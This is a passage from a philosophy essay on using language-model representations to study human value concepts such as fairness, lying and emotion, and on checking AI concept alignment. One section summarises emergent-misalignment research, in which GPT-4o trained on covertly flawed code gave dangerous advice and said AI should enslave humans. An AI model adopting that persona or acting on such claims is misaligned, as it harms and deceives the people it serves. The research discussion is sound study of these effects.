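If a value direction found in English also works in Swahili, it is less likely to depend on quirks of English vocabulary. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Human Value Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages and three families of models. They computed a difference of means for each concept in each language and used it to identify the positive text in new pairs. Even for the smallest models, accuracy across the concepts averaged more than 65% in languages in their training data.

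The directions themselves matched less well. In one Llama 2 model, trained mostly on English, the directions for other languages resembled one another more than they resembled the English ones. In a BLOOMZ model with a more balanced mix of languages, the four languages with the least training data (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) had the least similar directions. The amount of training text in a language therefore seems to affect how a model represents a value, regardless of what speakers of that language think.

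The study can't show that people in different cultures share these concepts, because the researchers used Google Translate to turn English examples into the other 15 languages. A model might match a Swahili sentence to its English equivalent and apply a concept it learned mostly from English. The fairness examples came from a dataset about stereotypes, and in many languages the nearest word for "fair" may have less to do with stereotypes than the English word does. To study Swahili speakers' concepts, researchers would need examples that Swahili speakers wrote and labelled.

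### Emotion concepts

Emotion concepts are useful for comparison because they are evaluative but usually less disputed than moral ones. People who disagree about whether a tax is fair can still agree that someone is angry about it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied 171 of these concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged its activations over those stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions.

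These emotion vectors varied most along a direction from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The order of emotions along it had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant they are, for the 45 emotions that had ratings. Another direction tracked how intense or calm an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. Psychologists find the same two dimensions in people. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports a similarly stable arrangement across eight datasets in five languages.

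Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, since even simple word vectors might reproduce it. A more demanding test used a message from someone who says they feel great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the vector for "terrified" became more active in later layers, most of all just before the model replied. The rest of the message stayed the same and sounded cheerful, so the model must have used learned information about the dose. This response resembles applying a concept to a case more than a match between similarities does.

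The vectors also affected the model's choices between activities. The researchers scored the activities with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into about a 77% preference. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303 points.

Critics have mostly asked whether such results show that a model has emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors change Claude's output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model could inherit the relations between fear, anger and joy from human text without having emotions itself, and that steering doesn't rule this out. These objections apply to treating the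 model as a second concept user with emotions like ours, not to using it as an instrument for studying human concepts.

### One direction for good and bad?

Pleasantness is the main dimension of these emotion vectors, it was prominent in the embeddings, and it was mixed up with moral goodness in GPT-3.5. So models might have one general direction for good and bad, with fairness, kindness, pleasure and perhaps even good workmanship near the good end. If they do, that is some reason to suspect that people's value concepts have a common core too.

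The most striking evidence for a general direction comes from *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Its answers included dangerous advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

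Training may have pushed the model towards badness in general, but bad code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on equally insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, and that model didn't become misaligned. The effect seems to depend on the assistant secretly harming the person it is supposed to help.

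The other main explanation is that the model learned to play a type of character. Models learn from text by many kinds of writers, and guessing what kind of person is writing helps to predict what comes next. Suppose that 1% of assistants are malicious and 99% are helpful. Malicious ones hide a flaw in half of their code, while helpful ones leave one in by mistake once in a thousand times. After one flawed answer, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

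$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

A reader who reached this conclusion would also expect bad advice on other subjects. If the user had asked for a flaw and both kinds of assistant would have given one, the probability would stay at 1%. The numbers are invented, and training a network isn't literally this calculation, but the calculation explains both of Betley and colleagues' results without assuming a general concept of badness.

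Later work on the model's internal features also favours the character explanation. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, OpenAI researchers compared SAE features before and after this kind of training. They called the feature that best controlled the bad behaviour a "toxic persona", and the texts that activated it most were largely quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it made a normal model misbehave, and steering against it made a misaligned model behave better. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a direction taken from one misaligned model could suppress bad behaviour in models trained on different harmful data. That result fits either explanation, since many kinds of training could strengthen a direction for a concept of badness or one for a bad character.

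Value directions seem to affect groups of traits too. When Han and colleagues steered a model towards power in text-based adventure games, it sought power more and committed more ethical violations. Steering it towards benevolence reduced both. A character explanation predicts these results if people in stories who want power also tend to break rules, but a general direction for bad conduct would produce the same results.

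Researchers could better distinguish these explanations by comparing a neutral report of a crime with a speech by the criminal. A feature for badness should be active in both, because both describe something bad, while a feature for a bad character should be much more active in the speech. Researchers could also train a model to write tasteless poems or clumsy but harmless code. If all badness shared one direction, this training should make the model at least a little more likely to give cruel or dishonest answers. If the model has instead learned a character type, it should mostly act like an incompetent writer.

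Even if the character explanation is right, we would still learn something about people. A model that predicts cruel advice from someone who hides security flaws has probably learned that human writers expect vices to go together. This expectation may be part of the shared concept BAD PERSON, or it may come from fiction, where villains tend to be bad in several ways. The expectation is much weaker evidence about whether people have a single concept of badness, because someone can expect cruel people to be dishonest and still see cruelty and dishonesty as quite different wrongs.

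## What this evidence can do for conceptual analysis

The fifth premise is that facts about what people share bear on conceptual analysis. If this premise were false, even a model that perfectly captured how people use a value word would not help philosophers. Philosophers disagreed about the premise long before language models existed.

### Does conceptual analysis answer to facts about people?

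Kölbel sorts philosophers by how they respond to his dilemma. Some take concepts to be part of people's psychology or of a group's practices, which makes surveys and experiments relevant. Others identify a concept by its defining rules. If someone defines a concept of truth by the rule that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, logic alone determines whether the rule leads to a contradiction for "this sentence is false", so no survey could change the result. A third group has been dominant since W. V. Quine attacked the idea of truths that hold by meaning alone. Its members think they are using imaginary cases to study knowledge or free will directly, much as a chemist studies water rather than people's concept of it.

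Evidence from models bears most directly on the psychological view. It can help to show whether a definition fits the concept that raised the question, though not what follows from the definition. Peter Strawson raised the problem of fit against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace everyday concepts with exact scientific ones. Strawson thought this would only change the subject.

For the third group, people's verdicts matter only if people are good at recognising the thing in question. Chemists could discover that water is H₂O whatever anyone thought about it. Lying seems harder to separate from how people classify what they say to one another, so facts about people probably matter more for LIE than for WATER.

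### Surveys and their critics

The philosopher Frank Jackson accepted in 1998 that people's intuitions about cases are an empirical matter, but he thought philosophers could usually discover those intuitions by consulting their own or by asking their students about a case. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) explains that experimental philosophers accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, one philosopher reported that everyone he asked found it absurd that an injured soldier might have a severe pain without feeling it. Reuter and Sytsma then gave 57 people a story about soldiers who show no sign of pain until a battle is over. About 70% said that during the battle such a soldier "has a pain but doesn't feel it".

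Surveys have also found patterns that few people would have predicted. In a 2003 study by Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company starts a project to increase profits, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the project harms the environment, 82% of people say he harmed it intentionally, but when it helps, only 23% say he helped it intentionally. One possible explanation is that the concept of intentional action is partly moral. Another is that the concept is purely descriptive, but disapproval distorts how people apply it. A third is that the concept is descriptive and people apply it correctly, but the harm changes something else it depends on, which may be the alternatives people consider. The percentages fit all three explanations, but only the first would require an analysis of INTENTIONAL to mention morality.

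Some critics say that surveys are irrelevant because philosophers don't use intuitions as evidence. On their reading, a Gettier case contains an argument that the belief isn't knowledge because it is true only by coincidence. Others say that quick answers from untrained people are poor evidence, and that we should trust philosophers' considered judgments. Sytsma and colleagues answer that philosophers' verdicts vary too, and that irrelevant features of a case can sway them. Expertise also needs reliable feedback, which chess players get when they misjudge a position and lose the game. A philosopher who misjudges Ana's case may never find out.

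Unstable answers are a more serious problem for surveys. Shaun Nichols and Knobe described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. When they asked instead about a particular man there who kills his wife and children, only 28% said he wasn't fully responsible. It isn't clear from the answers which question better reveals people's concept of responsibility, or whether either does.

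### What activations could add

Asking a language model the same questions mostly produces more verdicts. Philosophers could still learn something from verdicts that differ from people's, and *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* proposes research in which the two aren't expected to match. But anyone who wants to explain people's verdicts needs to know what produces them, and the model's activations might help with that.

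Language model representations could reveal distinctions that people draw without reporting them. Someone who says that a company chairman harmed the environment intentionally may not know whether blame influenced her answer. A model that has learned to predict such answers might have separate patterns for foreseeing a result, wanting it and deserving blame for it. Researchers could then see which patterns are associated with the word "intentionally". This would give them a hypothesis about people, which they could test by asking people about new stories.

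Models also make it easy to test thousands of controlled cases. Survey researchers use few stories because people get tired. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) used 14 stories with 400 participants, whereas a model can process 10,000 versions of Ana's story in an afternoon. Most of this advantage doesn't require activations, because the probability a model assigns to the word "lied" is already a graded measure.

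The clearest reason to look inside a model is that researchers can intervene causally on its representations. Rewriting a story to make the chairman less blameworthy usually changes other things, such as what he knew or how much damage he did. With a model, researchers could leave the story unchanged and erase the blame pattern. They could also erase the pattern for perceived harm to compare theories of morality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a precedent. Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed the model's behaviour.

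Suppose researchers removed the blame pattern and the model then predicted "intentionally" equally often for harm and for help. This would suggest that blame matters, but it wouldn't show whether the concept is partly moral or whether disapproval distorts its use, because blame affects the verdict on both explanations. They differ in whether that influence is a mistake, which an intervention can't measure.

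Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to show whether models have states such as beliefs, and that research should be grounded in behaviour. They are writing about the model's mind, but their advice also applies to conceptual analysis. If a pattern inside a model doesn't help predict how the model or people will behave, a philosopher has little reason to consult it.

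### How independent is the evidence?

Whatever activations reveal about people's concepts must have come from people in some way. Let $C$ be people's shared concept, $T$ the training data and $A$ the model's activations on stories that a researcher has chosen. If the concept affects the activations only through the training data, then

$$I(C,A) \le I(C,T)$$

so the activations can't carry more information about the concept than the training data did. They can make the information easier to find, as a microscope does without adding anything to the slide. They can also tell a philosopher something new if the training data contains evidence that surveys haven't collected.

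The training data also contains philosophers' own theories. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models propose and repair definitions. They point out that these theories may be why models produce decent analyses of much-discussed concepts such as lying, consent and knowledge.

Ana's case can't reveal this contamination, because most philosophers and most people agree that she lied. Misleading truths, such as George's denial that he put peanuts in his guest's food, are more useful, because most philosophers don't count them as lies. Participants in a study by Wiegmann and colleagues judged ten of 14 misleading statements to be lies, and the ratings closely followed how far people thought the speaker had committed herself to the false suggestion. If a model classifies such statements as misleading but not lies, it probably reflects the philosophers' view. However,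 an earlier study with 20 participants found that people mostly didn't count such statements as lies, so researchers would need to survey people about the exact stories they use.

Text about a scientific concept can also overrepresent experts' views. Astronomers excluded Pluto from the planets in 2006, but Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, estimate that in late 2022, 60% to 80% of British and American users of a survey website still had a concept of PLANET that included Pluto. A model trained on encyclopedias and news reports might match the astronomers' concept and misdescribe the one most people have.

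Post-training shapes a model according to its developer's choices. For example, teaching a model to discuss gender carefully may change how the model applies the concept WOMAN. Developers also influence the base model, because they choose and filter the text it learns from.

### How philosophers already use models

Three of four recent projects in this area use what models write, and only one, a study of British conversation, uses model activations. The earliest of the four, *Conceptual engineering using large language models* (Allen, 2023), builds on the philosopher Jennifer Nado's proposal that people who want to improve concepts should design *classification procedures*, or steps for deciding whether something belongs to a category. Allen gave GPT-4 a definition and a short description of something, had it write a rationale using the definition, and then asked whether the thing belonged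 to the category.

He tested three definitions of PLANET and three of WOMAN, each on 50 examples that the database Wikidata places in the category and 50 that it doesn't. The best definition of each concept led to only two disagreements with Wikidata. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.98-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.96$$

and even the worst definitions scored 0.92.

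These scores are less impressive than they look. The best definition of PLANET was the one astronomers adopted in 2006, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun. Only eight known objects meet it, yet GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 examples Wikidata lists as planets. At least 41 of those 49 don't meet the definition, so GPT-4 seems to have relied on an ordinary concept that includes planets of other stars. The prompt probably encouraged this by asking for an argument that the thing *is* a planet.

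The results for WOMAN are suspicious for the same reason. On Haslanger's definition, being a woman involves being systematically subordinated, so the definition should exclude some people who meet the dictionary's definition, "an adult female human being". But both definitions agreed almost perfectly with Wikidata. Researchers could check whether a model is applying a definition by attaching it to a made-up word instead of "planet" or "woman".

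In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir use models' outputs to study *prototypes*, the typical examples that people associate with a concept. The early model GPT-2 continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". ChatGPT's responses tend to treat "she" as referring to a nurse rather than a doctor, even when this makes no sense in context. Nobody would put these associations in a definition, but they can still affect how people think about the jobs.

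Models can also exaggerate people's biases. Rudolph and colleagues cite a collection of images in which cooking was about 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on it increased the disparity to 68%. Researchers who find a bias in a model's output therefore have some reason to look for it in people, but they can't assume it is as strong in people. Rudolph and colleagues also suggest that removing biases from models could help change people's prototypes, since people increasingly read what models write. They acknowledge that designers would have to decide which associations to remove.

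Haket and Daniels, in *BERT’s Conceptual Cartography*, take the approach that uses activations. They collected 24 words, such as "duty", "truth", "family" and "planet", from recordings of 1,251 everyday conversations in Britain. For each occurrence, they took the word's activation from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and grouped similar activations to draw a map of the word's uses. They also measured how much of the variation lies along a single line,

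$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variation along the $i$-th main direction. A high value suggests that people use the word in a fairly uniform way. A low value warns anyone who wants to redefine the word that a single change may not reach all its uses.

Even the map for "planet" was complicated. Such maps are a more detailed version of the conceptual cartography that Pence settled for, since BERT takes account of the words around each occurrence. But Haket and Daniels kept whichever number of dimensions separated the groups most clearly, which for 22 of the 24 words was two out of about a thousand. The resulting maps are readable but may lose distinctions an analyst needs. The groups may also reflect topics. A map of "duty" would probably place duty on imported wine far from a nurse's night duty, and might still not show what people think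 a duty is.

Drucker and Mahowald had models play a game popular with philosophy students, in which one copy of a model attacks a definition with a counterexample, another repairs the definition, and they repeat this many times. They used 20 concepts, including LIE and GAME. The starting definition of GAME was "an activity done for fun", and the first counterexample was poker played by a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy it. All five human raters accepted this counterexample. A later counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted this as a game that the repaired definition wrongly excluded, but four of the five raters said it wasn't a game.

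The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students rated a sample of 60 counterexamples that Opus had written. On average, they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual rater, Opus accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. But the raters often disagreed with one another. Kappa was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of raters, and 0.42 between Opus and the raters' majority verdict.

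In 50 rounds of play with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of its accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The models mostly added exceptions. Newer models may play better, but a philosopher can already use the early rounds as a source of ideas, because she can judge the cases herself and one good counterexample in three is enough to be useful.

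Activations could help explain the bad counterexamples. If Opus groups make-believe with chess and football internally, its concept GAME may be broader than the raters'. If it doesn't, Opus may simply accept counterexamples too readily, which would produce similar written answers.

### From what people call fair to what is fair

Researchers could know exactly how people use "fair", including which wages they call fair and what they infer from this, without knowing which wages *are* fair. In a society where nearly everyone thinks it fair to pay women half as much as men for the same work, an accurate description of usage would include that judgment. A woman who objected wouldn't be misusing the word, and nobody could answer her by pointing out how most people use it.

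Such a map has a limited role in the philosopher John Rawls's method of reasoning about justice. People start with confident judgments about cases and look for principles that explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible, and they continue until the judgments and principles fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

A map of usage could supply some of the starting judgments and expose conflicts between them. Suppose people in a society accept paying women less but think it unfair to pay left-handed workers less, because being left-handed makes no difference to the work. They already accept a principle that counts against paying women less, which gives anyone who objects to that practice a good argument. But Rawls wanted to start from judgments that people make calmly and without a personal stake in the answer, whereas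 a model also learns from angry people and from employers who benefit from low wages. The map also doesn't show which judgment to revise, since the society could become consistent by paying left-handed workers less too.

Another reply is that ordinary use partly determines what a word refers to. People talked about water long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and their use of the word helped determine which substance chemists were investigating. Jackson has defended a similar view of ethics, on which a word such as "fair" refers to whatever best fits the role it would play in people's moral thinking after they had debated and improved that thinking. On this view, a map of present use is some evidence about fairness itself, but the majority can still be wrong about women's wages if their other beliefs about fairness count against what they think about those wages.

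But the relevant role is the one "fair" would have after the debate, which isn't in today's text. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further difficulty by imagining another planet where people use moral words for the same purposes as we do but apply them by different standards. If use determined reference in this way, "fair" would refer to different things on the two planets, and their inhabitants would only appear to disagree about what is fair. Yet it seems that their disagreement would be real. So anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about fairness from the map must first defend a view about what moral words refer to.

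### A study of Ana's case

LIE is an easier concept to test, because people can decide whether Ana lied without deciding how wrong it was. The target is the concept English-speaking adults share. Surveys already suggest that it follows the belief view, but defenders of the falsity view reply that people may be answering from Ana's viewpoint and overlooking that her statement was true, or may be saying "lied" to express disapproval. Telling people to answer from their own viewpoint has made no difference, which weakens the first explanation. Disapproval is harder to remove from a survey, so a study of activations should focus on it.

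For the stimuli, researchers would write 400 new situations, such as a question about a train, a second-hand car or a closing time. Each would have eight versions, which vary whether the speaker believes what she says, whether it is true, and whether the listener suffers. The versions would vary harm separately because false statements usually do more damage than true ones, so a model could confuse falsity with harm. None of the 3,200 stories would contain words such as "lie" or "honest". The researchers would use half the situations to choose their methods and keep the other half for the test.

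Researchers would need a base model with public training data, such as one from the OLMo family. They could remove from that data any discussions of lies that turn out to be true, then train a second copy of the model on the rest. If both copies gave the same results, philosophers' theories probably wouldn't be the cause. Stories like George's would provide another check, and a post-trained version would show how much the developer's choices matter.

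The researchers would find a direction for *accuracy* in the model's representations using clocks, maps and notices that are right or wrong, and one for *disapproval* using stories about vandalism and queue-jumping. They would leave lying out of both sets, because training probes on examples labelled as lies would again mean deciding the answer in advance.

**Interventions.** In stories like Ana's, they would first shift the model's activations along the accuracy direction, so that it treats her true statement as false. They would then measure how much more likely the model becomes to predict that a well-informed observer will call the statement a lie, inaccurate or insincere. Falsity is all that matters for INACCURATE and makes no difference to INSINCERE, so these two concepts provide a scale:

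$$s = \frac{\Delta_{\text{lie}}-\Delta_{\text{insincere}}}{\Delta_{\text{inaccurate}}-\Delta_{\text{insincere}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in the log-odds of that description. If the changes were 0.6 for "lie", 0.2 for "insincere" and 4.2 for "inaccurate", $s$ would be 0.4/4.0 = 0.1, and falsity would have little influence on what the model predicts people will call a lie. If "inaccurate" barely changed, the intervention would have failed and $s$ could not be interpreted.

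In a separate test, the researchers would erase the disapproval direction. They would also add and erase random directions of the same size to check that the effects are specific. They would then add an ending in which the listener accuses the speaker of lying and she replies that what she said was true. They would measure whether the model predicts that the observer will accept this defence.

**Rival predictions.** Falsity might also be typical of lies without being required, so there are three views to compare:

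| Test | Belief view | Falsity view | Falsity is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $s$ | near 0 | near 1 | in between |
| Erasing disapproval | affects Ana's case and ordinary lies about equally | makes "lie" much less likely in Ana's case than for ordinary lies | has a slightly larger effect on Ana's case |
| "But it was true" | is no defence | is a full defence | is a partial defence |

**Human comparison.** The researchers would publish the model's predictions before asking roughly 2,000 people whether the speakers lied. Landes and Reuter taught people the astronomers' definition of a planet in one survey and tested them hours later in another that appeared unrelated, so that participants wouldn't guess what the researchers wanted. This study could do the same, with participants rating how much they disapprove of a speaker in one survey and saying whether she lied in the other. Some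 stories should make the deception admirable. For example, a woman who believes her friend is at home might tell a violent gang that he is at the library, when he has actually gone there.

This comparison would also show whether looking inside the model was worthwhile. For each story, researchers could predict the share of people who say "lied" from earlier surveys, from the model's answers alone, or from its answers together with the results of the interventions. If the interventions didn't improve the predictions, philosophers could just ask the model or ask people.

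A philosopher who defends the falsity view should give it up as an account of the shared concept if four results occur together: $s$ is near 0 in both copies of the model, erasing disapproval affects Ana's case no more than ordinary lies, people say that the woman lied to the gang, and they reject the defence that her statement was true. The falsity view predicts the opposite of each result, so together they would have a high likelihood ratio. A defender of the belief view should be equally worried if most people said that the woman hadn't lied, and if the model stopped predicting "lie" for Ana once disapproval was erased.

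If the model and the people disagreed, the people's answers should count for more, because the question is about their concept. A philosopher who thinks we *ought* to reserve the word "lie" for false statements could accept all these results without changing her mind.

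## Checking whether an AI's value concepts match ours

The study of Ana's case would use a model to learn about people. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system already knows roughly what people mean by "honest" and "harmful", and wants to know whether the system sorts cases the same way. She treats the model as a user of these concepts and people's judgments as the standard.

A mismatch can cause harm even if the system follows its instructions. Suppose a shop tells its AI assistant never to mislead customers, but the assistant's concept MISLEADING covers only false statements. When a customer asks whether a kettle is reliable, the assistant can truthfully answer that nobody has ever returned one, without mentioning that the shop only started selling it that morning. This answer misleads the customer but complies with the instruction under the assistant's concept.

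### Why concepts come before values

*Value alignment* is the goal of getting AI systems to act on people's values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that it depends on *concept alignment*, which means that the system represents a situation with the concepts people use. They work in a setting called inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches someone act and tries to infer what she wants. The observer sees a path $\zeta$ and looks for the reward function $R$, a score for each outcome, that best explains it:

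$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Standard methods assume that the person plans with a correct picture of which actions lead where. But people simplify, so Rane and colleagues have the observer infer the person's simplified picture, or *construal*, $\tilde{T}$, along with her rewards:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

In one example, Alice wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can only reach through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't realise this, so she goes to the restaurant.

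Some invented numbers show how badly an observer can go wrong. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On two of them the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, both places are on an open street and she goes to the bakery. Suppose also that people choose the place they prefer 95% of the time when they think they can reach both, and otherwise go to the one they can reach. An observer who starts at even odds and assumes that Alice knows about the building calculates the probability that she prefers the bakery as

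$$\frac{0.05^2 \times 0.95}{0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.95^2 \times 0.05} = 0.05$$

An observer who thinks there is an even chance that she doesn't know about it gets

$$\frac{0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.95}{(0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.95) + (0.95^2 \times 0.05 + 0.05)} \approx 0.91$$

They saw the same trips and reached nearly opposite conclusions. More trips in the same proportions would only make the first observer more confident.

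Rane and colleagues found the same thing in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers overlook. When a walker overlooked the shortcuts and preferred a goal that usually couldn't be reached without them, the standard program confidently inferred the wrong preference. The program that also inferred construals identified the right one, as did 70% of the 100 people who watched the same paths. In the three easier scenarios, at least 98% of people were right. But the instructions told participants that walkers might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show how often people consider that possibility without being told.

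There is also a limit on how much reward the mistake can cost. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the future counts. This factor is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could be very expensive for a system that plans far ahead. This is a worst case, and most mistakes would cost less.

Alice arguably has the concept of an unlocked building and just has a false belief about this one. The argument still applies to value concepts. Suppose a father gives the bigger slice of cake to the child who laid the table. An observer who thinks fairness means equal shares will infer that he doesn't care about fairness, while one who knows that it can also mean reward for effort may infer that he does.

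A system can also misjudge fairness because another of its concepts differs from ours. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of young children who think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult could both want equal shares and still disagree about whether the juice is fairly divided, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. So we need to check both an AI's concept FAIR and the concepts it uses to describe what people are sharing.

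### Do human-like similarities make learning safer?

If concept alignment matters, a system that represents the same similarities between actions as people do should learn human values with fewer harmful mistakes. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Two hundred people rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people per scale. Another 200 people judged how similar pairs of actions were.

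The learner was a simple program that took its similarities between actions from one of 20 language models. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten available actions and received a score based on people's average rating of that action. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

A program's estimate of how people would rate a new action can depend on which actions it treats as similar. In a simplified case, the program has learned that people rate stealing a quarter at 5 out of 100 and paying for a coffee at 80, and it must estimate the rating for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. If it treats the refusal as four times as similar to stealing as to paying for coffee, a weighted average gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20, and the program will probably avoid refusing to pay. If it treats the refusal as four times as similar to paying for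 coffee as to stealing, because both involve paying for a service, the estimate is 65.

Programs that used more human-like similarities between actions generally chose better actions. For morality, the correlation between how human-like the similarities were and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. For fairness, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.35. In a control experiment, a program that based its similarities on the number of characters in each description chose about 594 immoral actions in 1,000 steps of learning, compared with 38 when it used people's similarity judgments.

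The results for safety during learning were more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like similarities chose slightly more actions rated below 50, the cutoff for a bad action. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these were just under the cutoff, and that the programs chose far fewer severely bad actions. Human-like similarities also didn't help predict how difficult people would find new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person.

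All of these models are now old, and the task was too easy even for the chatbots of 2024. When nine of them played the game directly, most chose less than one immoral action on average, and the correlation between human-likeness and the ratings of their choices was only 0.1. So the study is fairly good evidence that human-like similarities help a system learn values from a few examples. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that can already identify which actions people condemn but may not act accordingly.

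### Would any learner find our concepts?

Some researchers hope that capable systems will arrive at human concepts without being taught them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that some summaries of the world are more useful than others, so many kinds of learner will settle on roughly the same ones. An astronomer predicting a planet's orbit can treat its star as a single point with a mass, because almost nothing else about the star matters at that distance. Any other learner with the same task would have reason to do the same. The resemblance between language models fits this hypothesis, though shared training text could also explain it.

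Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set out conditions under which one learner's concepts must be translatable into another's. Take two separate regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. You can work out the temperature from either region alone, which they call *redundancy*. Once you know it, examining one region tells you nothing more about the other, which they call *mediation*. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Their main theorem concerns two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

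$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \;\text{ and }\; X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Lambda' = g(\Lambda)$$

Here a learner could work out $\Lambda'$ from either part alone, so $\Lambda'$ is something the parts have in common. $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell show that a version of this result also holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

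We can apply the theorem to text. Suppose we split a huge collection of English writing in half at random, and either half is enough to work out how most people use "fair". Any model that accounts for everything the two halves have in common must contain that usage in some form. This is a good reason to expect strong language models to have something close to the shared concept FAIR. But the argument doesn't cover cases that people rarely write about, because neither half would settle whether those cases count as fair.

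Wentworth distinguishes between the things people care about and human values themselves. A mother cares about her daughter, and anyone studying the family would find a concept of the daughter useful. It is less obvious that they would need a concept that matches how the mother weighs her daughter's interests against a stranger's. Wentworth once put the probability that the hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about at around 70%, and later at 85% or more. He is less sure that it covers values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures.

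In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) thinks that if the hypothesis were false, most technical approaches to alignment would fail, because nobody could reliably translate human instructions into the AI's terms. He attributes the view that it is false to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10% to 20%.

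Yudkowsky replied in a comment that is milder than the view Wentworth describes. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI thought about electrons much as we do. But he expects larger differences in concepts that concern actions, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the make-up of whoever holds them. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on the mind doing the understanding, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. DISGUSTING is perhaps another example, since a being that never eats or falls ill has no reason of its own to group rotten meat with open sores. Yudkowsky thinks human values are reflective too, so an AI wouldn't necessarily learn them just by learning about the world.

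Several commenters on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* reply that people are part of the world, and one adds that we could probably learn what an alien species finds easy without having minds like theirs. This reply is especially strong for language models, because their training rewards them for predicting what people will write. Wentworth also thinks an AI might well have our concept EASY TO UNDERSTAND for predicting people, but he doesn't expect it to use the concept in its own thinking as we do.

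*The Grounding Gap* (2026) somewhat supports the idea that make-up matters. When models listed properties of abstract concepts, they gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer internal states and emotions. All 21 models agreed with people far less than people agreed with one another, and the models agreed more with each other than with people. But the models gave these properties by default, and they might do better if asked to predict what people would list.

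So the objection is much stronger against the claim that an AI will think with our value concepts than against the claim that it will have them. An extreme example from the discussion of Wentworth's post is an AI that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. Its simulation would include people, and therefore their concepts, but the AI would never use those concepts to decide anything.

### Four separate questions

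A check on a value concept therefore has to answer four questions:

1. Does the model have the concept?
2. Does it draw the boundary where people do?
3. Does the match hold in unfamiliar cases?
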